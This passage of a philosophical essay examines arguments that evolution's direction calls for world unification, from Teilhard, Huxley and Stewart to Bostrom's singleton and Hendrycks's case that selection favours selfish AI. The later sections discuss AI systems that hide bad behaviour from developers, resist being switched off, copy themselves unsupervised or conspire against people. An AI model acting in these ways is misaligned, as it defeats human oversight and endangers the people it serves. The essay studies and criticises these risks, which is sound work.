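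Teilhard gave machines a secondary role in this forecast. In his 1947 essay "The Formation of the Noosphere", he suggested that radio and television were already linking people in a kind of shared consciousness. He thought electronic computers would relieve the brain of tedious work and speed up thought. But the minds he expected to converge were human. He valued computers as aids to human thinking and did not predict that they would become thinking members of the noosphere themselves.

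Teilhard insisted that people would become more fully themselves by uniting, and he saw the totalitarian states of his time as a distortion of the union he hoped for. He welcomed the final convergence largely because he believed it would unite people in love and bring them to God. Someone who does not share that belief could accept his whole forecast and still dread the outcome.

The biologist Peter Medawar reviewed the book in the philosophy journal *Mind* in 1961 and called most of it nonsense. He complained that Teilhard presented the book as science without arguing scientifically. For example, Teilhard used the word "energy" for a spiritual force that draws things towards greater complexity and consciousness. The word made this force sound physical, but nobody could measure it. Medawar also denied that there was any scientific evidence that evolution advances along a main line.

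These criticisms are about the forecast and leave open whether Omega would be good. They apply less to Huxley, who relied on ordinary natural selection and admitted that most lineages make no progress. But he also claimed that biologists had found a direction "in evolution as a whole". His evidence came mainly from the one line of descent that led to humans, and a biologist who started from bacteria or beetles would probably not have found the same direction.

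### Broad's critique

The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad reviewed Huxley's 1943 lecture in *Mind* in 1944. His central point was that even if Huxley was right about where evolution is going, the study of evolution cannot show that any end is good. It may show whether we can reach ends we already know are good, how we could reach them, and what we would have to give up.

Suppose that a single world culture would double the rate of scientific discovery but wipe out several thousand languages. Research on how cultures evolve might establish both facts, but it would not establish whether the discoveries are worth the loss of the languages. Unlike Moore's argument, this criticism does not depend on any theory about what "good" means, so the example of water and H2O does not affect it.

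Huxley's wording makes the missing step easy to overlook. He wrote that when humans claim to be the highest type of organism, they are stating "a biological fact". Biologists can establish that humans have more control over their surroundings than other animals and a greater capacity for abstract thought. But calling humans "highest" for these reasons adds the judgment that control and thought are what matter.

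### Is Huxley's standard circular?

Huxley's best answer is that he never treated the direction of evolution alone as a reason for approval. He rejected most trends, and he identified the progressive one partly by the values it had produced. So if evolution led to creatures with enormous power and intelligence but nothing worth living for, he could consistently deny that this was progress.

This answer works against the charge that he would have to applaud whatever evolution produces next, but it doesn't explain how he knows that the values in his definition are really valuable. It would be circular to say that they are valuable because progressive evolution produced them, since he has already used them to decide which evolution counts as progressive. It would not help to say only that evolution produced them, because evolution also produced cruelty, as his grandfather had pointed out.

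Alternatively, he might say that we recognise the value of things like knowledge, love and beauty by experiencing them and thinking about them. This is quite plausible and avoids the circle. But then the direction of evolution appeals to us because of values we already recognise, and Huxley has not provided the "external standards" for human values that he promised. He called the result *evolutionary humanism*, and *One World, One Faith* (2007), a study of his search for unity, finds liberal values and philosophical idealism in it alongside the biology.

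One seemingly value-free test of progress that Huxley used was whether a trend leaves room for further major change. But some ancient microbes did better on that test than any mammal has, since all complex life descends from them. If the test instead asks whether a trend leaves room for further *progress*, we need to know what progress is before we can apply it.

A more modest version of Huxley's view is compatible with Broad's criticism. We can start from the judgment that individuals should have rich and satisfying lives, and then use what we know about evolution and history to work out which institutions help. But the case for world political unity then depends on whether a world government would give people better lives than separate, cooperating states would, and Huxley's account of evolutionary progress does not establish whether it would.

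## John Stewart's Evolutionary Manifesto: a duty to build a planetary society

John Stewart, a member of a research group on evolution and complexity at the Free University of Brussels, has written the fullest explicit argument that the direction of evolution gives us a duty to unify the world. Julian Huxley and Teilhard de Chardin are his obvious predecessors, but Stewart relies on natural selection throughout and gives God no role. Stewart (2008) argues in *The Evolutionary Manifesto* that living things have kept joining into larger cooperative groups, that the next such group would cover the whole planet, and that people should dedicate themselves to building it. He also anticipated Hume's objection and responded to it.

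### From molecules to a planet

Stewart's history begins with molecules that copied themselves. Groups of these molecules formed simple cells, groups of simple cells formed complex ones, and groups of complex cells formed animals, some of which formed hives, packs and troops. Humans followed the same pattern, first living in families, then in bands, tribes and eventually states. At each step, the groups formed in the previous step combined into larger ones.

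Stewart explains the trend by the advantages of size. A bigger cooperative group commands more resources, so it can survive a wider range of dangers. A planetary society, for example, might deflect an asteroid, which the dinosaurs could not do. He also sees a trend towards greater "evolvability", the ability to discover good adaptations, as blind mutation was followed by sexual reproduction, then learning, then science.

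Cheats are the main obstacle to cooperation. An organism that takes the benefits and gives nothing back will usually do better than its neighbours that contribute. Stewart argues that evolution has overcome this many times with constraints that punish cheats and reward contributors, so that members benefit themselves by helping the group. The constraints have to be stronger than the members, or the members will escape them. But whoever controls the constraints can exploit everyone else, so the controllers' interests must also be aligned with the group's.

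In his plan for the world, Stewart applies the same idea to nations. Each country gains if the others cut their carbon emissions while it carries on as before, so he thought voluntary agreements such as the Kyoto Protocol had almost no chance of working. He argues that a global government could enforce the cuts as easily as the United States government enforces regulations on its states.

The new society would manage the planet's matter, energy, living things and technology. Stewart thinks that at first it would be "more vegetable than animal", with no unified consciousness and little ability to act as a whole. Once most of its members had embraced evolutionary goals, it would begin to form its own plans. It could then spread through the galaxy and join with societies from other planets, until the universe became a living organism.

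Stewart calls the people who work for this "intentional evolutionaries". In *Strategies for Advancing Evolution*, Stewart (2009) advises them to recruit the wealthy and powerful. He says converts in governments and companies should favour fellow believers for promotion and steer funds towards the cause, even where their organisation does not openly share the cause's goals. He adds that they will avoid seriously damaging the organisation. Still, quietly spending an employer's money on a private cause is the sort of behaviour that Stewart's constraints are meant to prevent. He could reply that this cause benefits everyone, but people who misuse power often believe that about their own causes.

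### AI inside the planetary society

Stewart thinks global governance must constrain AI to serve society's interests. In the next sentence, however, he predicts that sufficiently developed AI "will choose to adopt evolutionary goals" for the same reasons that sufficiently developed humans will.

The two claims are consistent if AI needs constraining only until it matures. But Stewart thinks humans adopt evolutionary goals because they already prefer life to oblivion and then learn what life's survival requires. An AI could learn the same facts without having this preference. If "sufficiently developed" means "very intelligent", Stewart needs evidence that intelligence produces the preference, and he offers none. If it means "having come to value the survival of life", the prediction is nearly true by definition and doesn't help a government decide how to treat a particular AI.

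Even an AI that adopted evolutionary goals might not be safe for people. Stewart hopes for a planetary being that will "repeatedly sacrifice what it is for what it can become", and an AI with that attitude might decide to sacrifice humans. His later paper, *The Trajectory of Evolution and Its Implications for Humanity* (Stewart, 2019), describes a global organisation under human governance, with AI as part of the technology it manages. The advice to constrain AI therefore seems better founded than the prediction that AI will adopt evolutionary goals by itself.

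### "Oughts" from other "oughts"

Stewart uses "naturalistic fallacy" in the loose sense, for any attempt to get an "ought" from facts alone. He says that his own argument derives its "oughts" from other "oughts" together with relevant facts. Written out, it goes roughly like this:

1. People ought to favour life over death and oblivion. (This is the value premise.)
2. Life from Earth will survive in the long run only if humanity deliberately follows the trajectory of evolution.
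3. The next step on that trajectory is a unified global society.
4. So people ought to build a unified global society.

This argument succeeds as a reply to Hume because its first premise, like its conclusion, contains an "ought". Moore's open question is not a problem for it either, because Stewart does not need to define "good" as "more evolved". He can treat following the trajectory as a means to survival, just as someone who wants to stay healthy treats exercise as a means to health.

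Because the argument succeeds here, its conclusion depends entirely on its premises. The second premise is the very strong claim that life will survive *only if* people follow the trajectory. If there were another way to survive, a person could accept the value premise and still decline to build a planetary society.

In the 2019 paper, Stewart argues that if humanity wants "above all else" to survive and thrive indefinitely, it must align itself with the trajectory, just as a person who wants above all else to live must not swallow a fatal dose of poison. The comparison is of limited help, because we know from many cases what poison does, but nobody has observed a planetary civilisation either follow the trajectory or ignore it. Also, few people want survival "above all else". Parents risk their lives for their children, and most of us would refuse to enslave half of humanity to secure its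 survival.

### How widely people share the value

Stewart thinks sufficiently developed beings are likely to hold certain values universally, and he regards the preference for life over oblivion as the most fundamental of these. The phrase covers several different preferences. Nearly everyone would rather live than die this week, and most people probably want humanity to continue after their own death. Far fewer care whether some descendant of Earth's life, in whatever form, exists in five billion years. Stewart's argument depends on something close to this last preference, but the value seems widely shared mostly because people hold the others.

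Stewart concedes that some people may never develop the value in his sense, because they care about their own lives and pleasures and would not mind if everything ended when they died. He compares people who fail to adapt to the evolutionary view with children who never manage to leave home and cope with school. This makes the claim of universality hard to test, because anyone who disagrees can be described as insufficiently developed.

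The later paper calls the relevant values "near-universal" but says that few people have yet reached the level of thinking needed to see what follows from them. Stewart compares this to the abolition of slavery, which in his view had to wait until enough people could imagine themselves in the position of a slave. His position is coherent, since people can hold a value for centuries without noticing what it demands. But it doesn't follow that everyone who learned to think about evolution on a large scale would agree with him, and he cites no survey or experiment to suggest that they would.

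Another problem is that Stewart relies on a preference for life over death, which is plainly a product of natural selection, while wanting people to free themselves from the desires that evolution gave them. He calls what we now find important "an illusion produced by evolution to control our behavior". If an evolutionary origin discredits the desire for status or romantic love, he needs to explain why it does not discredit the preference for life too. Stewart says that standing back from one's desires tends to weaken the selfish ones and strengthen those that support evolutionary goals. That would help his case, but he has not shown it to be true.

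Stewart appeals to lasting significance as well as survival. He argues that if humanity died out and left no trace, all its art, science and suffering would have been for nothing, "as if it never happened". Many people find this argument compelling, but a doctor who cured a child's painful illness in 1950 did the child some good whether or not anyone is alive in a billion years. If only what lasts for ever mattered, a planetary society that eventually ended would matter no more than a village. Stewart answers that we can never know that any ending is final, because there may always be some wider process that life could join. This gives a reason to keep going only to someone who already thinks that significance depends on permanence.

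In *Evolutionary Success*, the biologist Daniel McShea (2023) warns against starting with one standard of success, such as what the evolutionary process promotes, and slipping into another, such as human happiness. Success by one standard is no evidence of success by the other. Stewart's phrase "survive and thrive" combines the two. He does want people to have good lives, and his global society would abolish war and starvation. But he also wants people to become able to find satisfaction in whatever evolution requires of them in the future. If we could remake people to enjoy anything, any future they survived could count as thriving, and survival would be the only standard left.

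### One system or several

Even if we accept the value premise and care about the survival of life above most other things, it is unclear whether we should want a single global system, because a single system can fail everywhere at once.

One of Stewart's own examples supports the other side. He observes that every civilisation until now has been temporary, and he credits isolated monasteries with preserving spiritual knowledge through periods of war and destruction. They could preserve it because they stood apart from the societies collapsing around them. A world with several independent centres would have some of the same protection.

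Stewart argues for unity because he thinks the worst dangers come from having several centres. Separate nations can fight a nuclear war or fail to control global warming, and either disaster would reach all of them. He also thinks a collapsed civilisation could not recover, because it would already have burned the fuel that was easy to reach.

Whether a unified world is safer depends on how likely divided societies are to destroy one another, as some made-up numbers illustrate. Suppose a unified world has a 10% chance of permanent collapse over some period, while a divided world has three societies, each with a 30% chance of collapsing for its own internal reasons. If those collapses are independent, the chance that all three societies collapse is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, so the divided world is safer even though each society in it is more likely to collapse than the unified world. Now add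 a chance *q* that the three destroy one another. The total risk becomes *q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.027, which passes 10% when *q* is above about 7.5%. Stewart may be right that the real risk of mutual destruction is high enough to favour unity, but that is a judgement about weapons, politics and the climate, and we can learn almost nothing about it from the history of cells joining together.

Some arrangements also fall between full unity and full independence. Stewart cites the European Union as proof that former enemies can stop fighting, but its members have kept their own governments and armies, and one has left. The example is at least as good an argument for cooperation that allows withdrawal as it is for a single world system.

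Unity might also make the members less independent. Stewart promises that global governance would restrict people only as much as necessary and would increase variety, as happened when earlier groups formed. A body does contain many kinds of cell, but each is far less independent than a cell living alone. McShea (2016), in *Three Trends in the History of Life*, connects the growth of larger wholes with a loss of autonomy in their parts, which he calls "machinification". Stewart can say that people, unlike cells, would design their own constraints and could protect their freedom. The promise of freedom would then depend on the design, since in the biological precedent the parts lost autonomy.

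### Inexorable, yet liable to stall

The Manifesto describes a dynamic that "has been moving inexorably since the first stirrings of life" towards a unified global organisation. It opens by warning that evolution on Earth will stall unless people drive it on purpose.

Stewart's comparison with an embryo partly reconciles the two statements. He imagines an embryo that develops by itself up to a certain stage and then continues only if it wakes up and decides to. On this view, the trend was inexorable in the past but is now conditional. His reason is that a planetary society would have no rivals on Earth, so competition could not improve it as it improved cells and animals.

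This makes the advice more sensible but weakens the forecast. If competition drove the earlier steps and cannot drive the next one to completion, the earlier steps are poor evidence that the next one will happen. Stewart (2014), in *The direction of evolution*, considered the trends "likely to culminate" in a global entity. Five years later he wrote that there was "no guarantee" of success and that civilisation might end this century. Both claims can be true, but the likelihood of a global entity now depends on how many people choose to pursue it, whereas the earlier steps did not depend on cells or wolf packs making such a choice.

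Stewart expects global crises and the economic benefits of peace to help with the first stage by pushing nations towards some form of world governance, whatever their citizens think about evolution. Only the later stage, in which the society acquires goals of its own, depends entirely on converts to the evolutionary worldview. Even so, he thinks humanity's willingness to embrace that worldview will probably decide whether it takes its one chance.

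The inexorable version remains useful mainly as encouragement. Stewart advises activists to point out, in every debate they join, that campaigns for global solutions are part of a great evolutionary dynamic. This may well raise morale. But activists are needed only because the dynamic could fail, so their opponents can reasonably ask why its past success is a reason to support it.

### Has selection driven the trend?

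The most complex living things today have more levels of organisation than anything alive three billion years ago. McShea and Changizi (2003), in *Three puzzles in hierarchical evolution*, identify three main increases: the origins of complex cells, of multicellular individuals, and of animal colonies integrated enough to count as individuals. They also found that new levels arose at an increasing rate, at least until early in the present geological eon, which began about 540 million years ago.

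The cause of the rise is much less clear. Stewart thinks selection drove it. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould offered a simpler explanation of rising complexity, which Stewart describes fairly. Gould argued that life began about as simple as it could be, so it could only become more complex.

Suppose a thousand lineages start with one level of organisation, and each is equally likely to gain or lose a level, except that none can fall below one. After a long time most will still be near the bottom, but a few will have reached three or four. The maximum and the average will both have risen without any bias towards gains. Biologists call this a passive trend, as opposed to a driven one, in which gains are more likely than losses. McShea accepts that the rise in levels over the history of life may be passive.

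One way to tell the two apart is to compare how often lineages gain and lose organisation. There have been too few major transitions for reliable statistics, so *Increasing hierarchical complexity throughout the history of life* (Marcot and McShea, 2007) traced smaller changes in how tightly integrated a group is, using evolutionary trees published by other biologists. *Phylogenetic Tests of Directional Bias in Hierarchical Evolution*, a 2004 conference abstract, reports results from the same kind of test. Most of the analyses could not rule out equal rates of increase and decrease, and decreases were more common in several groups.

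Failing to rule out equal rates does not show that the rates are equal, and a test on few cases can miss a modest bias. The small changes might also behave differently from the large ones. Still, a force strong enough to move life "inexorably" in one direction should be detectable in these trees, and the groups that leaned the other way are awkward for Stewart.

Evidence on body size gives Stewart's account a little more support. Heim, Payne and colleagues (2017), in *Hierarchical complexity and the size limits of life*, found that organisms became larger mainly through two jumps in complexity, each of which added a level of organisation, as Stewart's account would suggest. Growth between the jumps contributed much less. But they also found that the overall pattern fits an expansion away from a minimum size, and two jumps in more than three billion years are a weak basis for predicting a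 third.

Stewart lists Maynard Smith and Szathmáry among the researchers who think that selection has driven the trend, but their support is uncertain because they doubt that there has been any general rise in complexity. Stewart can reasonably reply that his trend concerns integration, not other kinds of complexity, such as that of the many species in a rainforest. But this does not address the results of the tests on family trees, which measured integration.

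Stewart's main reply to Gould is that he has found the mechanism, which he calls management, meaning any process powerful enough to reward cooperators and suppress free riders. RNA molecules may have managed the chemistry of the earliest cells, and a company manages its employees by paying some and firing others. Management can also be spread among the members, as when insects in a colony inherit tendencies to punish cheats. In *Towards a general theory of the major cooperative evolutionary transitions*, Stewart (2020) criticises earlier theories and applies a common framework to cells, animals and modern human societies.

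The mechanism is plausible, and it explains how cooperation can survive among selfish members. But it produces a driven trend only if groups acquire effective management more often than they lose it, and a description of how management works cannot establish that. The case for a trend also depends on what counts as a step. By the narrow definition that West and colleagues use, a wolf pack or a nation may not belong in the same series as a complex cell.

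Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Stewart accepts that anyone who projects a trend into the future should make claims that could turn out false. He predicts that living things will consist of wholes nested within wholes, with powerful management at each level. However, biologists already knew about the nesting, and nobody can yet check his prediction that life on other planets will show it too. For the near future, he predicts that the threat of war and climate change will tend to bring about global governance, but may fail to do so before civilisation collapses. The arrival of global governance would seem to support the theory, but its absence would not refute it, because the theory allows the trend to stall.

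### Bacteria, bicycles and the leading edge

In an exchange with Stewart on the website Integral World, Andrew Smith, a writer with a background in molecular biology, pointed out that bacteria have lived for more than three billion years, mostly without joining anything larger. In *Evolution's Quiver*, he agrees that cooperation drives evolutionary progress and that some entity on the scale of the Earth is emerging. But he thinks that evolution leads to progress only sometimes, and that Stewart's argument requires it to always do so.

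Smith compares bacteria with bicycles, which people kept using after the more complex car arrived because bicycles are cheap and can go where cars cannot. Cars also created new uses for bicycles by carrying them to distant trails. Similarly, bacteria breed faster than animals and live in places animals cannot reach, and the evolution of the human gut gave them a new home. Smith adds that joining a group has drawbacks. Cells in a group usually lose the ability to move freely, and some lose the ability to reproduce. When certain slime moulds gather to form spores, many of the cells die.

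In *A Wider Perspective on Evolution*, Stewart replies that many bacteria did join. If mitochondria count, even the European Union is partly an organisation of highly modified bacteria. Other bacteria stayed out because cells can usually cooperate only while touching, and a clump of touching cells is too big for the gaps between grains of soil. Stewart expects people to overcome this by managing bacteria from outside, as they already do when they make cheese and yoghurt. Any microbes that remain independent will die when the Sun swells and engulfs the Earth, but those that people have taken into space will survive.

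In his rejoinder, *How Inclusive Is Evolution?*, Smith says this would require humans to control every living process on the planet, which they may never achieve or even want. He also doubts that being managed by humans makes a creature part of a higher form of life. Farm horses are not noticeably cleverer than wild ones, and a farmed pig plays much the same part in human life as a hunted boar did. If interacting with others were enough for membership, every organism that ever lived would have belonged to something larger, and the claim about evolution's direction would be empty. Smith prefers to say that evolution has a "leading edge", which some lineages reach while others go elsewhere or stay where they are.

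Smith calls the difference partly semantic, but it affects the forecast. Stewart uses the trend to predict that a global entity will emerge. When Smith points to lineages that do not fit the trend, Stewart answers that the global entity will eventually absorb or outlive them, which uses the prediction as evidence for the trend. Claiming only a leading edge avoids this circularity but gives a weaker forecast, because a lineage at the front may stop advancing or die out. Smith notes that the ancestors of modern humans were once so few that a change in their environment could have wiped them out.

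Smith also explains differently why a planetary form of life would be the only one of its kind. Early cells and animals had plenty of room, so they developed into many competing types. Humanity is running short of space and resources, and Smith thinks the Earth has room for only one such being. If he is right, the pressure to unite comes from crowding and should ease once life spreads to other planets. Stewart, by contrast, expects the joining to continue there.

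## Nick Bostrom and Dan Hendrycks: evolution as a danger to be controlled

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and Dan Hendrycks, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, both fear that unchecked competition could destroy what people care about. Bostrom argues that if this is where evolution is heading, only a world with a single highest decision-maker could change course. Hendrycks recommends safety research, regulation and international cooperation. Both want people to be ready to resist the direction of evolution, which Stewart wants people to follow.

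### How competition could remove what people value

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) criticises what he calls the Panglossian view, the belief that evolution will probably keep producing good things because it has already produced minds, knowledge and prosperity.

Bostrom objects that the past success may have been luck. Suppose life died out on 99.9% of the planets where it began, before anyone evolved who could think about it. Thinkers on the remaining planets would look back on an unbroken record of progress, just as we do. We would see such a record whether the odds were good or bad, so we can learn little about the odds from it. He also objects that even a reliable trend can end when conditions change.

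Bostrom gives two examples of where evolution might lead. In the first, people learn to scan human brains and run them as software, and these "uploads" can copy themselves and hire specialised mental modules. An upload might first hire a module to do its arithmetic, then others to handle its language and finally its decisions. Uploads that prefer to think for themselves, like people who knit their own cardigans, are less efficient and are gradually displaced by rivals. The result could be an enormously productive economy in which nothing is conscious, so nobody enjoys the wealth. Bostrom worries that these machines would feel nothing. He doesn't mind machines replacing biological humans, since he thinks a conscious machine's welfare would matter too.

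In the second example the workers are still conscious, but they spend all their time on repetitive work. Friendship, games, music and love have disappeared because they no longer help anyone compete.

Both examples may seem far-fetched because people today have time and money to spare. Bostrom thinks this surplus could be temporary. Most people don't try to have as many descendants as possible, and children take years to grow up, so the economy has been able to grow faster than the population. Uploads could double their numbers in days. No economy could keep up, and average income would fall towards the minimum an upload needs to keep running.

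Bostrom points out that advanced minds could hire auditors to inspect one another's abilities, much as bank lenders already trust account statements more than expensive watches. Art and humour therefore might not survive as ways of showing off, even though the peacock's tail has.

Bostrom does not predict any of this. He says we have no strong reason to accept or reject the assumption that evolution leads this way by default. The first example also requires that unconscious systems can do all useful work at least as well as conscious ones, which nobody has established.

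### Why Bostrom thinks only a singleton could prevent it

Bostrom thinks that trying to stop ruthless competitors from arising would fail, because some people alive today would happily copy themselves many times and give up leisure to get ahead. He prefers to change what competition rewards. For example, a government could tax the outsourcing of mental functions and subsidise minds that keep their consciousness and pleasures.

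Bostrom doubts that a free market alone would protect such minds. Richer competitors might rob them or push for laws that harm them, and their own values might drift over time. Even if everyone wanted such minds to exist in the distant future, each person might leave others to pay for it.

Even if one country controlled selection at home, selection could still operate between countries. Suppose that country accepts growth of 2% a year to protect its citizens' leisure, while a rival that doesn't protect leisure grows at 3%. If their economies start out equal, the rival's will be about 2.7 times as large after a century and about 130 times as large after five centuries. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, could control evolution, because it would have no outside competitors.

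His case for a singleton needs four premises:

1. Unregulated competition will, by default, eliminate worthwhile conscious lives or push them to the margins.
2. That would be a disaster, and people ought to prevent it if they can. (This is the value premise.)
3. They can prevent it only by controlling what competition rewards throughout the world.
4. Only a singleton can exercise that control.

The value premise is much easier to accept than the claim that more evolved things are better. Like T. H. Huxley, Bostrom denies that the fittest are the best, and he gives the example of a plague that kills every mammal. Most of the doubt therefore concerns the factual premises, and Bostrom leaves the first one open. He also treats the question of which policies make sense now as separate, because creating a singleton might make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

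### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom defines a singleton more fully in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), a short paper published in a journal in 2006. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone followed and enforced on everyone else. A world government would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach of Earth.

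Bostrom's "singleton hypothesis" is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, which he thinks is "more likely true than not". As evidence, he cites the growth of human societies from small bands to states, which Stewart also relies on, and the more recent rise of international bodies.

The trend has been less steady than this suggests. The United Nations began with 51 members in 1945 and now has 193, largely because empires broke up. As with Stewart's forecast, the competition that drove many earlier steps might not produce the last one. Bostrom has other grounds for his forecast, including the possibility that one group gains a decisive technological lead. He also acknowledges that technology could work against a singleton. Better surveillance would make central control easier, but wider use of cryptography, for example, could make it harder.

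Bostrom's singleton hypothesis covers more than unified AI. If all advanced cultures came to share fundamentally the same values, he would count that as a singleton too. So someone could agree that a singleton is likely without expecting AI systems to merge with each other or with humans.

Bostrom makes this forecast without endorsing the outcome, writing that singletons could be "good, bad, or neutral". A good one could end arms races and prevent a wasteful scramble for resources in space. A bad one would have no neighbours, so it would lack the outside pressures that now help to correct failing states. People in a badly run country can leave, copy reforms from abroad or watch more successful neighbours overtake it.

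### Hendrycks on natural selection among AI systems

Bostrom's examples are mostly about uploaded humans. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies a similar concern to the AI systems that companies and armies are building. He uses three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated:

1. Variation: the members of a population differ from one another.
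2. Inheritance, which Hendrycks calls retention: later members resemble earlier ones.
3. Differential success: some variants spread faster than others.

None of these conditions requires genes, and Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three. Different users want different systems, developers build new systems from old designs and data, and successful products attract customers and imitators.

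He also cites the Price equation, which describes how the average level of a trait changes. If copying is exact, the equation reduces to Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄, where z is the trait, w is the number of copies each member leaves, a bar marks an average, and Cov measures how much the trait and the number of copies vary together. Suppose half of all AI systems cut corners, and people make 11 copies of each of these for every 10 copies of a careful system. The share that cuts corners rises from 50% to about 52% in one generation, and to over 99% in fifty.

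Hendrycks expects selection to favour selfish systems, meaning those that spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend harm. In one of his examples, some companies tell their AI "don't break the law", while less responsible ones tell it "don't get caught breaking the law". The second instruction leaves more options open, so it will sometimes bring in more money, and competitors will be tempted to copy it. Systems that are hard to switch off will also tend to last longer.

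Hendrycks thinks the mechanisms that support cooperation in nature may not protect people. Animals often return favours, but humans may eventually have little to offer a far more capable AI. Hamilton's rule explains why relatives help one another, but AI systems are much more similar to one another than to us. A group of only AI systems may also outperform one that includes humans.

This is a forecast of many competing AI systems rather than a unified one. Hendrycks thinks this outcome would be bad for the AI systems too, because they might end up in perpetual conflict. He accuses some technologists who welcome AI as humanity's heir of "conflating evolution with progress and goodness". His own advice depends on the value premise that human wellbeing and control over the future are worth protecting.

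Some of Hendrycks's countermeasures apply to individual systems. Developers could train an AI to weigh several moral views, or give it an "artificial conscience", a separate module that blocks harmful actions. They could also inspect its internal workings for signs of deception. Hendrycks thinks each measure has gaps, so he wants to combine them.

Other measures apply to AI systems as a population. Hendrycks wants governments to regulate AI as they do aviation and to make treaties on it. He advises against giving AI systems rights for the next several decades, because rights would limit people's ability to remove dangerous systems. He also proposes an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of many AI systems, dependent on humans, that would stop any single AI from seizing control. The coalition could not stop an AI stronger than all the others combined, and Hendrycks warns that its members might conspire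 against people.

### Dogs, aircraft and domesticated AI

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that they will therefore become selfish. Dogs meet the same conditions, but breeders have often chosen gentle, obedient animals, so aggressive ones have left fewer puppies. The Price equation doesn't determine which trait spreads either. If careful AI systems and ones that cut corners started in equal numbers, and people made 11 copies of each careful system for every 10 of one that cut corners, the share that cut corners would fall below 1% in fifty generations.

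They argue that Hendrycks shifts between two meanings of "natural selection". His case that AI will undergo it uses the broad meaning, which includes deliberate breeding. But his examples of selfishness, such as lions that kill other males' cubs, come from blind selection, in which nobody chooses what survives. They think AI development is closer to domestication because people decide which systems to build and release. Engineers also redesign systems in large leaps and borrow ideas from rivals, so traits need not build up gradually along separate family lines, as they usually do in animals.

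Competition between companies does not have to make a technology more dangerous. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became safer while airlines competed, partly because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich make a similar case for nuclear power.

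These examples show that people can make safety profitable, but only if they can tell what is safe. Everyone notices a plane crash, but users may keep buying an AI that successfully misleads them. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has many more uses and its engineers understand less about how it works. They still don't think this amounts to blind selection for selfishness.

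Hendrycks answers the point about breeding in an appendix to his paper. He argues that people often cannot select the systems they would like, because a company that chooses the safer system may lose to one that does not. He adds that selecting for good behaviour can produce systems that merely hide bad behaviour. Volkswagen, for example, fitted its cars with software that reduced emissions only during tests.

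Boudry and Friederich find the argument from deception circular. An AI that hides selfish aims from its developers must already have such aims, so the hiding cannot explain where they came from. This is a good reply to the claim that selection would create a desire to dominate, but it is less effective against selfishness in Hendrycks's sense, which requires no such desire. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand, and a perfectly obedient AI could do that. Boudry and Friederich therefore weaken the prediction that AI will come to want power, but they do much less to show that companies under pressure will keep control of AI.

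Boudry and Friederich do not claim that domesticated AI would be safe, since an army could deliberately breed lethal systems. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI which went "feral", copying itself without supervision and competing for resources, could be a grave danger. They noted that this had not happened, since GPT-4 was not producing GPT-5 by itself. The line between domesticated and feral becomes harder to draw as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. Boudry and Friederich think intelligent systems would plan that work rather than leave it to blind selection, but this would help people only if the systems cared about people.

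### From "competition is dangerous" to "unify"

Even if competition is as dangerous as Bostrom and Hendrycks fear, unification may not be the only remedy. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers whether competition will push the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. He thinks this has happened before, when farming spread. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, so farming societies tended to win territory.

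Assadi describes three conditions that could each, in principle, stop such pressure. A world government could ban unwanted practices that give an advantage. Independent states could coordinate closely enough to do the same. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that communities could safely ignore their competitors.

Bostrom claims that only a singleton could control evolution, but he counts a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton, so his claim does not rule out the second option. The claim is nearly true by definition, because almost any arrangement that reliably controlled competition everywhere would qualify. It does not follow that governments should merge or that anyone should build a single ruling AI. Anyone who recommends either needs a further argument that looser arrangements would fail.

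Limited agreements have had some success. Hendrycks credits cooperation on nuclear weapons with stopping several countries from acquiring them. But he also describes a war in which leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their AI weapons but a 100% chance of defeat if only the enemy uses them. Leaders in that position may well take the risk. An agreement could remove the temptation only if it let each side check that the other was keeping its promise. The two sides would not need to share a government or agree about anything else.

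The danger in Bostrom's examples is harder to handle this way because it could come from almost any part of the economy. An agreement would have to restrict every practice that gained an advantage by sacrificing what people value, and the more it restricted, the more it would resemble a world government. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that institutions for monitoring dangerous technologies could centralise power that a totalitarian group might capture. So limited agreements may reduce the risk of tyranny without removing it.

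A community that could defend itself indefinitely could remain fully independent and keep its music and holidays however rich its neighbours became. Bostrom would still call the outcome a disaster, because competitors would take resources elsewhere in the universe that could have supported worthwhile lives. That judgment assumes that as much of the universe as possible should go to such lives, which is more demanding than wanting them to continue. Good defences could satisfy someone who holds the less demanding view, which is probably much more common and gives less support to a singleton.

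Assadi also notes that modern countries keep many customs and policies that seem to put them at a disadvantage. This may be because technology changes too quickly for selection to catch up, in which case selection pressure could return if progress slowed. Still, the survival of these countries suggests that losing an advantage doesn't necessarily mean disappearing soon.

### Caplan on permanent tyranny

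The economist Bryan Caplan gives a reason to fear unification itself in "The totalitarian threat", his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He argues that competition between governments pressures them to treat people well, since people and money can go elsewhere. This competition also lets everyone compare the results of different policies. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* similarly argues that people harmed by a world government could not escape by moving to another country.

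Competition between states may also end tyrannies sooner. In Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, Caplan explains that a totalitarian regime can last only if it finds successors who remain loyal to the system. While freer states exist, the regime must expose possible successors to foreign ideas or fall dangerously behind its rivals. The Soviet Union became much less murderous after Stalin died, and China changed course after Mao. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals, so it could shut those ideas out.

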